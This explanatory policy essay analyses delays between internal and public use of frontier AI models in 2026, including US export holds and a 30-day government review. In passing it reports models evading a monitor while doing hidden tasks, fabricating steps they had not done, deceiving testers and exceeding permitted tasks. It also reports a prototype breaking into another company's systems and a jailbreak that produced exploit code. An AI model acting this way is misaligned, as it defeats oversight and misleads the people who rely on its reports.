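The 24-hour check found no evidence that the model was pursuing goals of its own. The tested version refused to steal its weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys, even when testers pressed it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes invented steps it hadn't carried out.

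Anthropic later worked out why the check had missed the worst behavior. Long sessions were hard to simulate, and the worst problems were so rare that finding them would have taken a great many such sessions. Restricting the model to a small group kept the test safe but limited the variety of work the model faced, and the short deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Anthropic admitted that it hadn't known how much risk the early versions posed when it first used the model internally. It plans to repeat the check with future models, after rehearsing the tests on earlier snapshots.

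Anthropic based its fear that wide access would speed up attacks on test results. In about a month of tests on operating systems, web browsers and other software, Mythos Preview independently found thousands of serious flaws, 99 percent of which were still unfixed when Anthropic announced the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require it to withhold the model. The company judged that the risk of a catastrophe involving chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release.

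The limited release went to some 50 organizations. About a month after the announcement, Anthropic wanted to add another 70, and the White House objected. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that the White House cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing partners and the government. The objection was unrelated to testing the model before its first release, and it came too late to lengthen the internal-only period, which had ended on April 7. If it succeeded, it prolonged the internal-public gap for the 70 additional organizations.

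The White House's point about computing power suggests another obstacle to general release. Redwood believed Mythos Preview was much more expensive to run than earlier models. Anthropic didn't give this as a reason for withholding the model, but a company short of computing power might have had to ration such a model anyway.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally throughout. Its records of how often Claude succeeds at staff's coding tasks include the model before and after its April announcement. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training.

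The best argument against that conclusion is that defenders used the delay to find flaws. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the program that gave partners access to the model, they used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. An early general release would have let attackers look for the same flaws while almost all of them were unpatched. But Anthropic reported that people couldn't patch the flaws as fast as the model found them. Each week of delay therefore gave less protection than the number of discoveries suggests, and defenders could need a very long delay to catch up.

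### A shelved model and a pause on releases

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to a September Reuters story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

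It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, and this matters more than it did for Mythos Preview. A company that fears misuse by outsiders can keep using the model itself without contradiction, but a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a danger to the company running it. The company might still have good reasons to run such a model under close watch, such as finding the cause of the fault, but ordinary use would be hard to justify.

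OpenAI faced a similar choice with another unreleased model, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. During limited internal use, OpenAI found that the model took unwanted actions on long tasks, and it suspended access. It restored limited access after building new tests from these failures, training the model to behave better over long periods and adding monitoring that follows a whole session. A developer can therefore suspend internal use as well as delay release, so staff aren't necessarily using an unreleased model.

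OpenAI released a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026). Customers therefore got a new model perhaps only a month later than OpenAI had planned. Also in November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter safety requirements were slowing releases.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause doesn't appear to cover internal use. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, a promise that makes sense only if staff will use the models afterwards. Staff could therefore be using a new model within weeks, while its public release had no fixed date. No government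 had asked for this arrangement, which could lengthen the internal-only period by far more than a 30-day review would.

Lifland's condition for delaying release was that development slow too, and the announcement partly meets it. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. But smaller-scale research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If they are right, the pause on releases will widen the gap between internal and public models much more than the training delay will narrow it.

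Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If Dean Ball's account of the market is correct, pausing releases requires the same sacrifice. Anthropic's willingness to make that sacrifice counts against the idea that only a government would make a developer wait.

### What voluntary delays imply for the duration claim

OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for about six months without a government review, so a long internal-only period after June 2026, when the executive order called for reviews, would not by itself be evidence that reviews caused it. Abolishing review also wouldn't have brought Mythos Preview to the public in April. Government organizations tested the model before its limited release, but Anthropic attributes its decision to limit the release to what the model could do to other people's software.

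Nor can anyone find the effect of review by comparing average waits before and after. The two internal-only periods with reasonably good dates differ by more than four months, and a 30-day effect would disappear in that much variation. Suppose, generously, that waits have a standard deviation of only 60 days. The number of models needed in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30-day difference at the usual 5 percent level of significance, is then about:

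2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (60 / 30)² ≈ 63

That means 63 models released after a review and 63 comparable models released without one. The leading developers release frontier models far too rarely to supply that many, and models released several years apart would hardly be comparable.

A larger sample wouldn't remove selection bias. The models that governments most want to review are the ones with dangerous abilities, and developers have their own reasons to hold those back, so reviewed models would tend to wait longer than unreviewed ones even if review added no time. Mythos Preview would have been an obvious candidate for government review if the June order had existed in February. If officials had reviewed it, a later observer could easily have blamed them for a delay that Anthropic was going to choose anyway.

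The later cases are also less independent of government than the earlier ones. OpenAI released GPT-4 before any government had a review process, so the model's six-month wait could not have been caused by one. By the autumn of 2026, the US government had restricted models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a company might hold a model back partly to avoid another confrontation. Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards rules that he wanted Congress to adopt. Such a delay involves no review but might not have happened without the prospect of regulation, so counting it as part of the baseline would understate the effect of government.

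## The US government holds on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models that outsiders were already using and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a third. The dates of these holds are much clearer than those of the earlier voluntary delays, but there is far less evidence about what happened inside the companies while the holds were in force.

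### Anthropic withdraws two models

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available to the public, with filters that blocked many cybersecurity requests, including some that were probably harmless. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

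The government had already tested Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US and British officials, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat its safeguards. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department approved the launch a few days beforehand, in a report carried by The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

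At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a license. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality that quickly, so it cut off all customers' access to both models. Its other models stayed online.

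The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It was an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a license for a particular export. The department often sends such letters about chips bound for China, but this one was unprecedented in breadth, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary review, which gave the government no way to stop a release.

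Officials and reporters gave several reasons for the directive. The letter mentioned one of them, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics.

The reason that got the most attention was a jailbreak of Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with officials on the day of the order. The administration complained that Anthropic hadn't responded seriously.

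A third reason, unrelated to Fable's filters, was that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in law. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

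Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but outside specialists who reviewed the Amazon research agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. Fable 5 stayed under control for four more days. During that time, the government let some outsiders use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but kept the safer Fable 5 from everyone. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

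An informal hold on Mythos 5 continued for some former users after the legal hold ended. A license was "no longer required" for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to the June 30 letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before restoring access for its other Glasswing partners.

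### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day of the partial reprieve for Mythos 5. The company had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken to Lutnick two days earlier. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model to only about 20 partners. The government approved each partner individually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026).

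Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that officials had concluded Sol's capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. CAISI evaluated the model during the limited release, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI released the model publicly on Thursday, July 9, after the administration approved the release.

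OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that government control over who gets a new model shouldn't become "the long-term default". It said the arrangement kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks, and that it had agreed because doing so seemed the best route to a wide release within weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing who got access "company by company", without a law or a process.

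After the approval, Altman described the review more warmly, as a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Neither side has published a list of those concerns or of any resulting changes to the model.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public release | Glasswing partners | Unreleased |
| June 12 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Unreleased |
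| June 26 | Withdrawn | More than 100 US institutions | About 20 partners |
| July 1 | Public release | Selected US organizations | About 20 partners |
| July 9 | Public release | Selected US organizations | Public release |

Sol's public release came 13 days after its limited release, but the government may not have caused the whole delay. In the same announcement, OpenAI also said it was releasing the model in stages because tests couldn't capture every way people might use such a capable model, and because it wanted to learn from the first users whether its filters interfered with legitimate work. Talks with officials could also have delayed the June 26 limited release, but OpenAI hasn't published an earlier target date that would confirm this.

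### Who could use the models inside Anthropic

Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so the directive restricted work even in a San Francisco office. It didn't apply to employees with green cards, because permanent residents count as US persons. A rumor that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had lost access was false for this reason, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*.

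The number of people who lost access is unknown. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, but that includes citizens and green-card holders. No company has published its own figure.

Just Security reports that Anthropic enforced the directive on its own staff by preventing foreign employees from using both models. The June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), supports this. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to its "foreign national employees". The restriction on them therefore lasted two weeks for Mythos 5. It formally continued for Fable 5 until June 30, but this can't have mattered much to people who could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer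 safeguards.

Some reports describe a broader ban than the one in the public parts of the letter, which cover access to two named models. According to the fuller version of the Financial Times article, the directive stopped foreign researchers from developing the most advanced models. UBS's investor note *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade* mentions reports that researchers born in Britain and Canada could no longer do frontier work. Anthropic's lawyers may have read the letter cautiously because it threatened criminal penalties, but no public evidence confirms this.

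There is less evidence about American staff. The letter didn't bar them, and Anthropic's statements about suspending access for "all users" don't mention them. At least a few people must have kept using the withdrawn model, because Anthropic built and tested a new filter for Fable 5 during the hold. CAISI's researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. A reasonable guess is that American engineers also kept using Mythos 5 for everyday coding.

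There is also little evidence on whether work slowed down. Staff were confused at first, and one asked colleagues, "Does anyone know what to believe?", in a message the New York Times reviewed and NDTV quoted. According to Willison (2026), the employees Anthropic sent to Washington reportedly included the heads of its safeguards team and its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities. The hold therefore took up some senior safety specialists' time, an effect that days of lost sales don't measure.

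Employees who lost access could still use Anthropic's other models, none of which the directive covered. These included Opus 4.8 and presumably Mythos Preview, which research staff had found very useful in March. METR's October assessment is too coarse to show how much the loss mattered, because it measured progress over a whole year and two slower weeks would barely change the result.

There is also no public evidence that the hold delayed Anthropic's next releases. Showing a delay would require knowing the release dates the company had planned before the directive arrived.

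### The reported successor

Nine days after the directive, Anthropic had reportedly finished training a model more capable than Mythos 5. The claim came from Andrew Curran, who posts online about the AI industry. He couldn't confirm the model's name or whether Anthropic would release it, according to Yellow's *Anthropic’s Mythos Successor Is Ready, But Washington Still Holds The Switch*. The America First Policy Institute later repeated the claim, attributing it to "some reports", and added that the successor didn't face export controls.

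The second part of the claim is better supported than the first. A leaked version of the June 12 letter placed controls on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" and did not mention successors or equivalent models. If that text is accurate, a new model would have fallen outside the controls whatever its abilities. The later letters, which reporters also saw, refer to the same two models.

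If the successor existed, Anthropic's foreign employees could legally have used it while they were barred from the weaker Mythos 5. Anthropic may not have let them. It was negotiating daily with the Commerce Department and would have had good reason not to provoke it, and the department could have extended the controls within hours by sending a second letter.

OpenAI's case is firmer because the company disclosed it. In July, OpenAI had an internal research prototype more capable than Sol. The prototype became known after it and Sol broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI said it had never intended to release the prototype. A review that covered only Sol would therefore have missed OpenAI's most capable known model. But by OpenAI's account, the prototype isn't evidence that the company was hiding a product from reviewers. Developers built research models they never planned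 to sell long before anyone proposed reviews.

### Two short holds and the three claims

Neither hold is known to have lengthened an internal-only period. Outside users had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for three days before the directive, and Sol's first partners got access at the beginning of its hold. At most, the directive created a second internal-only period of two weeks for Mythos 5, and only if no outside users kept access. In mid-June, officials and executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's "most advanced models", though they may have meant Mythos Preview.

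The internal-public gap did grow. Brinton's comparison, with an average gap of about 5 points excluding the withdrawal and 5.4 including it, gives a rough idea of how much. The comparison covers about 215 days, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 of them. If g is the average gap on those 19 days, then:

(19 × g + 196 × 5) / 215 = 5.4

This gives a g of about 9.5, so the gap nearly doubled while the hold lasted. The result is approximate because both averages are rounded.

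METR's doubling time of 110 days implies that Sol's 13-day delay put the public behind by a factor of about 1.09 in time horizon. This effect is small, and it is even smaller if OpenAI would have released the model in stages anyway.

The directive may have done more to change developers' incentives than to delay any one model. Fable 5 had passed a government review before its launch, yet three days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw it with 90 minutes' notice. Other companies could conclude that passing a review doesn't protect a launch. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the license requirements again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce". A company that fears a sudden recall has a reason to keep its best model internal, where a recall would lose it fewer customers. This is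 an argument for predictable rules as much as against review, and Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for such rules.

The only documented change relevant to the use claim was a reduction in internal use, because foreign employees lost access. The government used an export control, which restricted access by nationality rather than by the risk of the work. An American researcher could presumably still have let Mythos 5 run unsupervised on company systems, while a British colleague couldn't have used it even for low-risk tasks such as checking a spreadsheet. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published how much computing power went to internal work in those weeks, so it is impossible to tell whether American staff used the models more.

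The net-risk claim depends partly on what the holds achieved. Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. But CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong, according to Anthropic, and weaker models could already do what the technique revealed. This fix therefore probably helped little. If a China-linked group had access to Mythos 5, ending that access could have been worth far more, but the government hasn't published any evidence about this. The June 26 letter refers only to "diversion risks" and to safeguards that Lutnick considered appropriate.

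The holds also delayed defenders' work. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and those outside the United States lost it for longer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a security research center at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that allied governments lost access just when they were supposed to be using the model for cyber defense.

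No one has publicly linked a serious internal accident at Anthropic to the 19 days without Fable 5, but this is almost no evidence that longer internal use is safe. If such accidents happened at random, on average once a year, the chance of having none in 19 days would be e^(−19/365), or about 95 percent. Even if they happened once a month, the chance would be about half.

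## The 30-day US review under Executive Order 14409

The June directive to Anthropic rested on export law. Executive Order 14409 set up a much less restrictive, voluntary review, in which officials can test a model for a limited time but developers don't need approval to release it. Whether such a review lengthens the internal-only period depends mostly on how early a developer can start the 30 days and when they end.

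### The procedure

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump gave federal agencies until August 1 to build a classified benchmark that tests models' advanced cyber capabilities. Officials use the benchmark to set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach it and are therefore "covered frontier models". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge of the decision instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The order doesn't mention NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it does require the agencies to consult NIST.

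The other was the voluntary framework for submitting covered models. The framework also lets developers work with officials to choose the "trusted partners", outside organizations that get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials who want more than 30 days, or who dislike what they find, therefore need another legal power to stop a release. The June directive showed that they have one, so developers may not feel entirely free to decline. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

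The benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model that was unusually good at AI research but no better than its predecessor at hacking might never count as covered. Officials designed the review around attacks on computer networks. It would detect the dangers that Apollo associated with internal use, such as secret research progress, only in models that were also strong at hacking.

### When the 30 days end

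News reports and legal summaries disagree about which release the review precedes. In an Associated Press story on the signing, O'Brien described a review lasting up to a month before public release. The law firm Taft, in its summary *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, writes that the period ends at release to trusted partners.

Taft is right. The order printed in the Federal Register counts the government's 30 days back from the date a developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is the first trusted partner.

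Under the order's wording, the whole review comes before any partner gets the model, so it falls entirely within the internal-only period. If the 30 days instead ran up to public release, officials could test a model while partners were already using it, as CAISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol during its limited release, and the internal-only period needn't grow. The order sets no maximum length for the partner stage that follows the review. A long partner stage would prolong the internal-public gap but leave the internal-only period unchanged.

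A smaller question is how to count the 30 days if a developer releases a model directly to the public, because there is then no release to "other trusted partners" to count back from. The sensible reading is that the 30 days end when anyone outside gets the model, but only people who have seen the framework know whether officials read it that way.

Because the period counts back from a planned date, a developer can in principle avoid any delay by starting early enough. An earlier version of the order gave the government 90 days. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called the cut to 30 a "game changer" because AI labs could now comply "without delaying new model releases", according to Insurance Journal (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) was more cautious and advised developers to work out whether their release schedules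 should allow for the 30 days.

The dates for Claude Mythos Preview, which predates the order, provide a check on Sacks's claim. The table shows how much later the model's limited release would have been if a review had taken the full 30 days.

| Date submitted | Delay with a 30-day review | Delay with a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 (first internal use) | None | 48 days |
| March 8 | None | 60 days |
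| March 24 | 16 days | 76 days |
| April 7 (ready for partners) | 30 days | 90 days |

Sacks was right that the cut from 90 days to 30 made a large difference. A 90-day review would have delayed the release by nearly seven weeks even if it had started on the first day of internal use. With a 30-day review, Anthropic could have submitted the model as late as March 8 without delaying the release. But Anthropic kept training the model after February 24, and the officials running the review reportedly want models as close to launch-ready as possible. Requiring a version from the last two weeks before launch would have delayed the release by at least 16 days. Sacks's claim holds only if officials accept a version that the developer is still improving.

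### Models under development

The order lets developers ask whether "model(s) under development" are covered. This looks like a way for the government to learn about a model before the developer's staff start using it, which they often do before training ends.

The text does not ensure that. Developers decide whether and when to ask, and the first clause deals only with whether a model is covered. The next clause covers access for testing, but it depends on a planned release. The America First Policy Institute found it unclear whether the first clause involves any government access during development and, if so, at what stage.

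To find out whether a model is covered, a developer probably has to work with the NSA. The benchmark is classified, so the developer presumably can't run the tests in its own office and send in the score. Either the NSA gets to use the model, or the developer provides cleared staff and a secure place to run the tests. But even if the NSA replied within a day that the model was covered, the developer could keep using it internally as before, because the order places no conditions on internal use. A company that plans no release never reaches the 30-day stage.

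Officials could still benefit somewhat from the clause. An early answer would let them book testers and secure computers before the model arrived, which would shorten the later review. They would also learn that a model with dangerous cyber skills existed, perhaps weeks before they could test it properly.

### The framework nobody outside can read

A White House official said the framework was complete by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. At a meeting a few days later, officials showed companies the final document but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so even participating companies have had to rely largely on memory, Axios reported in September.

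Their accounts suggest that the document leaves many questions unanswered. People in the industry still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review the models or exactly which models were covered. One source said the definition amounted to the government telling companies that "you know when you're making" a new frontier model. The framework reportedly applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release. It also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release.

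Axios reported that employees would have limited access to a model during its review, but didn't specify whose employees. Nolan tentatively took them to be the developer's.

However, the limit more likely applies to the people doing the review, in which case the developer's staff can keep using the model as usual. The order lists protection against insider risk among the conditions on the government's access, and Axios mentioned the limit together with high-security storage and detailed access logs. These precautions would suit a copy of the model that officials were handling. It would also be surprising if companies had agreed to stop using their best model for a month under a voluntary scheme, when researchers at Anthropic had come to depend on Mythos Preview within weeks.

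Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies and White House offices on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes for the group that the administration set up the process without any legal authority and now chooses which companies can release their products. The order doesn't give officials that power, but without the framework it is hard to tell how far practice has moved away from the order.

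The government replied on October 30 that it was withholding everything it had found, 30 records totaling 60 pages. It did have to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report from a small news site, describes the list:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May 24, which the government cites as its record of the framework's legal authority
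- 28 messages to AI developers, dated June 25 to September 17, naming trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release

These dates are some of the best public evidence that the process is in use. The first message went out the day before OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to its 20 partners, and the messages continued for six weeks after officials showed companies the framework. The messages don't show how many models were involved, since one model could account for many of them.

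The government said it withheld the messages because the names in them came from confidential customer lists sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. This suggests that developers propose partners from among their own customers and officials decide which of them get the model. That gives officials a good deal of influence over limited release, because a developer can't easily start one until it hears which customers it may include, and the order sets no deadline for the answer.

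### Whether there is a queue

A queue would make the wait longer than the testing itself. CAISI is the obvious agency to check for a queue, because it has tested frontier models for longer than any other US agency. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had already renegotiated its older ones. The agreements cover testing before public release, so CAISI can test a model while partners are using it, which the order does not allow. NIST says developers often supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can test these versions before a developer has finished building its filters, which makes it easier to test a model without delaying its launch.

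CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations by May, or about two a month counting from its first agreements with developers in August 2024. It may be able to complete many more in a busy month. Some of the 40 may have covered models already on sale.

CAISI has little money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The website of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gives CAISI's operating budget as $15 million. Its supporters want far more. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*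 proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computers, costing $67 million to $155 million a year.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. The government hired one director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The Associated Press calls the agency "tiny" and mentions other departures. By October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and planned to have three of its senior officials report to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

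A shortage of testers at CAISI wouldn't necessarily create a queue, because officials from several agencies carry out reviews under the order, and the NSA has far more staff. Coordination may be the bigger problem. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the June decision on Anthropic's models as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, in which CAISI's tests seem to have mattered little. If decisions are made that way, testers could finish in a week and the developer could still wait much longer for officials to agree, a delay that hiring more testers wouldn't shorten.

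Almost no actual review times are public. GPT-5.6 Sol went from limited to public release in 13 days, but OpenAI had been talking to officials before the limited release. On September 9, Axios referred to the release of Astra, a later OpenAI model and the first to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. Astra therefore came out at most 36 days after the August 4 meeting where companies saw the final framework. If OpenAI submitted it after that meeting, a full 30-day review would have left at most six days in a queue. OpenAI could have submitted Astra earlier or not at all, so this is only weak evidence against a long queue.

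No developer is known to have complained that its model was stuck behind someone else's. But companies that depend on officials' goodwill might not complain in public, and outsiders can't check the dates. By late June there were reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, which prompted the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to two White House officials. CAISI still publishes some work, but the recent model assessments on NIST's list concern Chinese systems with public weights, such as GLM-5.3, which came out in August. These show that CAISI can still evaluate models and publish the results, but Chinese developers don't wait for its evaluation before releasing a model.

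### American tests before British ones

In September 2026, the London newspaper City AM reported that US agencies had asked to test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute does. If so, the two reviews might run one after the other when they could run at the same time.

If each government needed 30 days, testing at the same time would take 30 days and testing one after the other would take 60. Mythos Preview's internal-only period was 42 days, so two consecutive reviews would have extended it by at least 18 days, even if the first had begun on the first day of internal use. A queue in either country would extend it further.

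Developers don't have to wait for the British institute, however, because it tests models by agreement with the companies. A developer in a hurry could release its model as soon as the Americans had finished. The main drawback would be that British testers had less time with the model before launch. A head start of a few days for the Americans would hardly matter. The two governments also have experience working in parallel, since they ran a joint evaluation of an unreleased model when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

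### Models that never enter the review

The America First Policy Institute worries less that review delays releases than that it misses the best models. The order's testing applies only to models that a company plans to release. The institute argues that a company could therefore use "undisclosed models", which only its own staff know about, to develop and use dangerous cyber capabilities without the government finding out. Its extreme case is Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever. The company has never released a model, so by the institute's account the government can't see what it has.

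The institute lists four problems, starting with lack of visibility. It overstates this problem when it calls undisclosed models "entirely unknown" to the government, because CAISI had tested leading unreleased models by May. But companies had shared those models voluntarily, and officials had no assurance of hearing about others, such as the OpenAI prototype that became known only after it had broken into another company's systems.

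The second problem is theft. A foreign government that stole an undisclosed model would have better hacking tools than the US government. Sharing the model with US officials would help them prepare for attacks that use a stolen copy, but it would not prevent the theft. It might make theft easier if officials kept their own copy, because the company's servers would no longer be the only target.

The institute's third concern is untrustworthy staff. It estimates that over half the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and that perhaps as many as half of all researchers are unvetted Chinese nationals. If both figures were right, nearly all the foreign researchers could be Chinese, which is hard to believe because these companies employ many Europeans, Canadians and Indians. The concern that an employee could misuse an undisclosed model doesn't depend on these numbers. But the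 institute's three remedies all give officials information or access, and none restricts what employees can do.

Its last problem is that a restriction on a named model doesn't cover the next version, an issue that came up in June with the reported successor to Mythos 5. This hardly applies to the order, because the NSA decides which models are covered by measuring their capability, whatever their names.

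### The three remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep the voluntary framework and read "under development" broadly. Developers would give the government access as soon as a model matched or beat their best existing model on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of training. This needs no new law. Because release would no longer trigger review, participating developers would have no incentive to avoid review by never releasing a model.

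The difficulty is the number of submissions. A model in training improves gradually, and once it has passed its predecessor, each further snapshot is the company's new best. Someone would have to run classified tests on each one. Even if five companies each passed the threshold only once a month, they would overload the hypothetical review team in the earlier queue calculation, which could handle four models. A rule that counted only large improvements would be more manageable.

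Under the institute's second option, the president would require top companies to give agencies such as the NSA and the Treasury access to covered models at the same early point. This would apply even to a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has no commercial reason to volunteer. But the institute doesn't identify a law that would let the president do this, and the order disclaims any power to require preclearance. Requiring access is arguably different from requiring preclearance, since the company could proceed without permission, but the access requirement would still need a legal basis.

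This option would also involve sharing the most secrets. The institute wants agencies to use the models for defense as well as test them, so more people would have access and there would probably be more copies. Companies would worry about leaks to competitors. For its assessment of Anthropic's research in October, METR had to leave out most of its best evidence for that reason, even though it was a single evaluator that Anthropic had invited in. Bringing in security agencies would provide a check on the concentrated power that Apollo feared inside companies, but it would also give those agencies early use of tools that courts, Congress and the public knew nothing about.

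Under the third option, companies would report regularly, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury and CAISI. They would give the benchmark scores of their best undisclosed models, the computing power used to run them, and known weaknesses in the models and the systems they run on. The president could make the reporting voluntary or compulsory.

Reports are the best place to start. They don't lengthen the review queue or delay releases, and officials could use them to decide which models to examine more closely. The computing figures would also be direct evidence of whether internal use rises during a review, if companies broke them down by week. The list of weaknesses is the risky part, because a single collection covering several companies would be very useful to a thief. Officials could do most of this work without it.

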